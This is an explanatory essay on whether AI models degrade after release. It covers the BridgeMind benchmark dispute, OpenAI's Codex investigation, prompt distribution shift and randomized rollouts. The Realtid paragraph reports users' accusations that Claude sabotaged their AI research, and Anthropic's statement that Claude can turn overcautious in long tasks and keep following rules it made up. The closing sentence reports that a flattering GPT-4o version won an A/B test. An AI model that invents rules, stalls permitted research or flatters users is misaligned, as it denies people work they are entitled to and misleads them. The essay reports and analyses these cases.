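A test result does not necessarily strengthen a complaint. On April 12, 2026, the company BridgeMind announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on its benchmark and called this proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. The researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the earlier result came from six tasks and the later one from 30. On the six tasks common to both, the model had gone from 87.6% to 85.4%, apparently under a different scoring method. Anthropic had fixed the deletion bug two days before BridgeMind's announcement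 and introduced the length limit four days after it. Users had been right that Claude Code was worse in March, but this benchmark result was poor evidence for it.

Users have made similar complaints about models in which no one has found a major fault. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, many users accused OpenAI in 2023 of making GPT-4 "dumber", while the company denied that it had significantly changed its models after release. A denial is weak evidence too, especially since Anthropic employees publicly rejected users' strongest accusations less than two weeks before the company confirmed its three faults.

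OpenAI investigated more thoroughly in October 2025, after growing complaints about its coding agent Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a team spent a week only proposing and checking possible causes. The team found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. One bug made the agent switch languages mid-answer, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Some older processors performed slightly worse, and the team removed them. Long sessions also lost accuracy each time the agent replaced the conversation with a summary to save space, which happened in a growing share of sessions.

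The team also found that users were connecting more external tools to Codex, and recommends simple set-ups for the best results. People can therefore get worse results because they have started using a product differently. But the investigation does not show that nothing else changed. Tibo writes that evaluations "confirmed equal performance" between versions of the program, but does not give a margin or the number of tasks.

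Users' requests also change in other ways. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared models trained on earlier prompts with models trained on prompts from the same period as the test. The older the earlier prompts were, the more often GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the answers of the more recently trained model. An unchanged model can therefore become less suited to what users ask, although the study only compared it with a newer model and did not measure whether its own answers got worse.

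Users who correctly notice a problem may still be wrong about its cause. The Swedish article *Användare hävdar att Claude försöker sabotera* (Realtid) reports that several users accused Claude in late 2026 of deliberately sabotaging their AI research. Anthropic denied training it to do this. The company said it had restricted some research abilities in one version, and that Claude can become overcautious in long tasks and keep following rules it has made up. A user whose work keeps failing can't easily tell whether the cause is deliberate sabotage, restricted abilities or overcaution.

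### From complaints to a controlled comparison

Complaints are more useful when engineers can trace them. OpenAI gave Codex users a form for reporting good and bad results, and linked each report to the hardware that produced the answer. With this and better internal tools, the team sorted through more than 100 issues a day. Anthropic had found tracing harder in 2025 because its privacy rules restrict engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not reported. It has promised tools for investigating feedback without weakening users' privacy.

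A gradual release can also provide a control group. If the company chooses at random who gets the new version first, a viral post or a tighter usage limit affects both groups equally. Detecting the 80 extra complaints per million users in the example, using a one-sided test with 80% power, takes about two million people in each group. The largest chatbots have enough users: OpenAI reported 500 million a week in 2025. But the release must last long enough for complaints to come in, and the company must choose a measure that reflects the degradation. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o compared two groups of users, and the version that flattered them did better.
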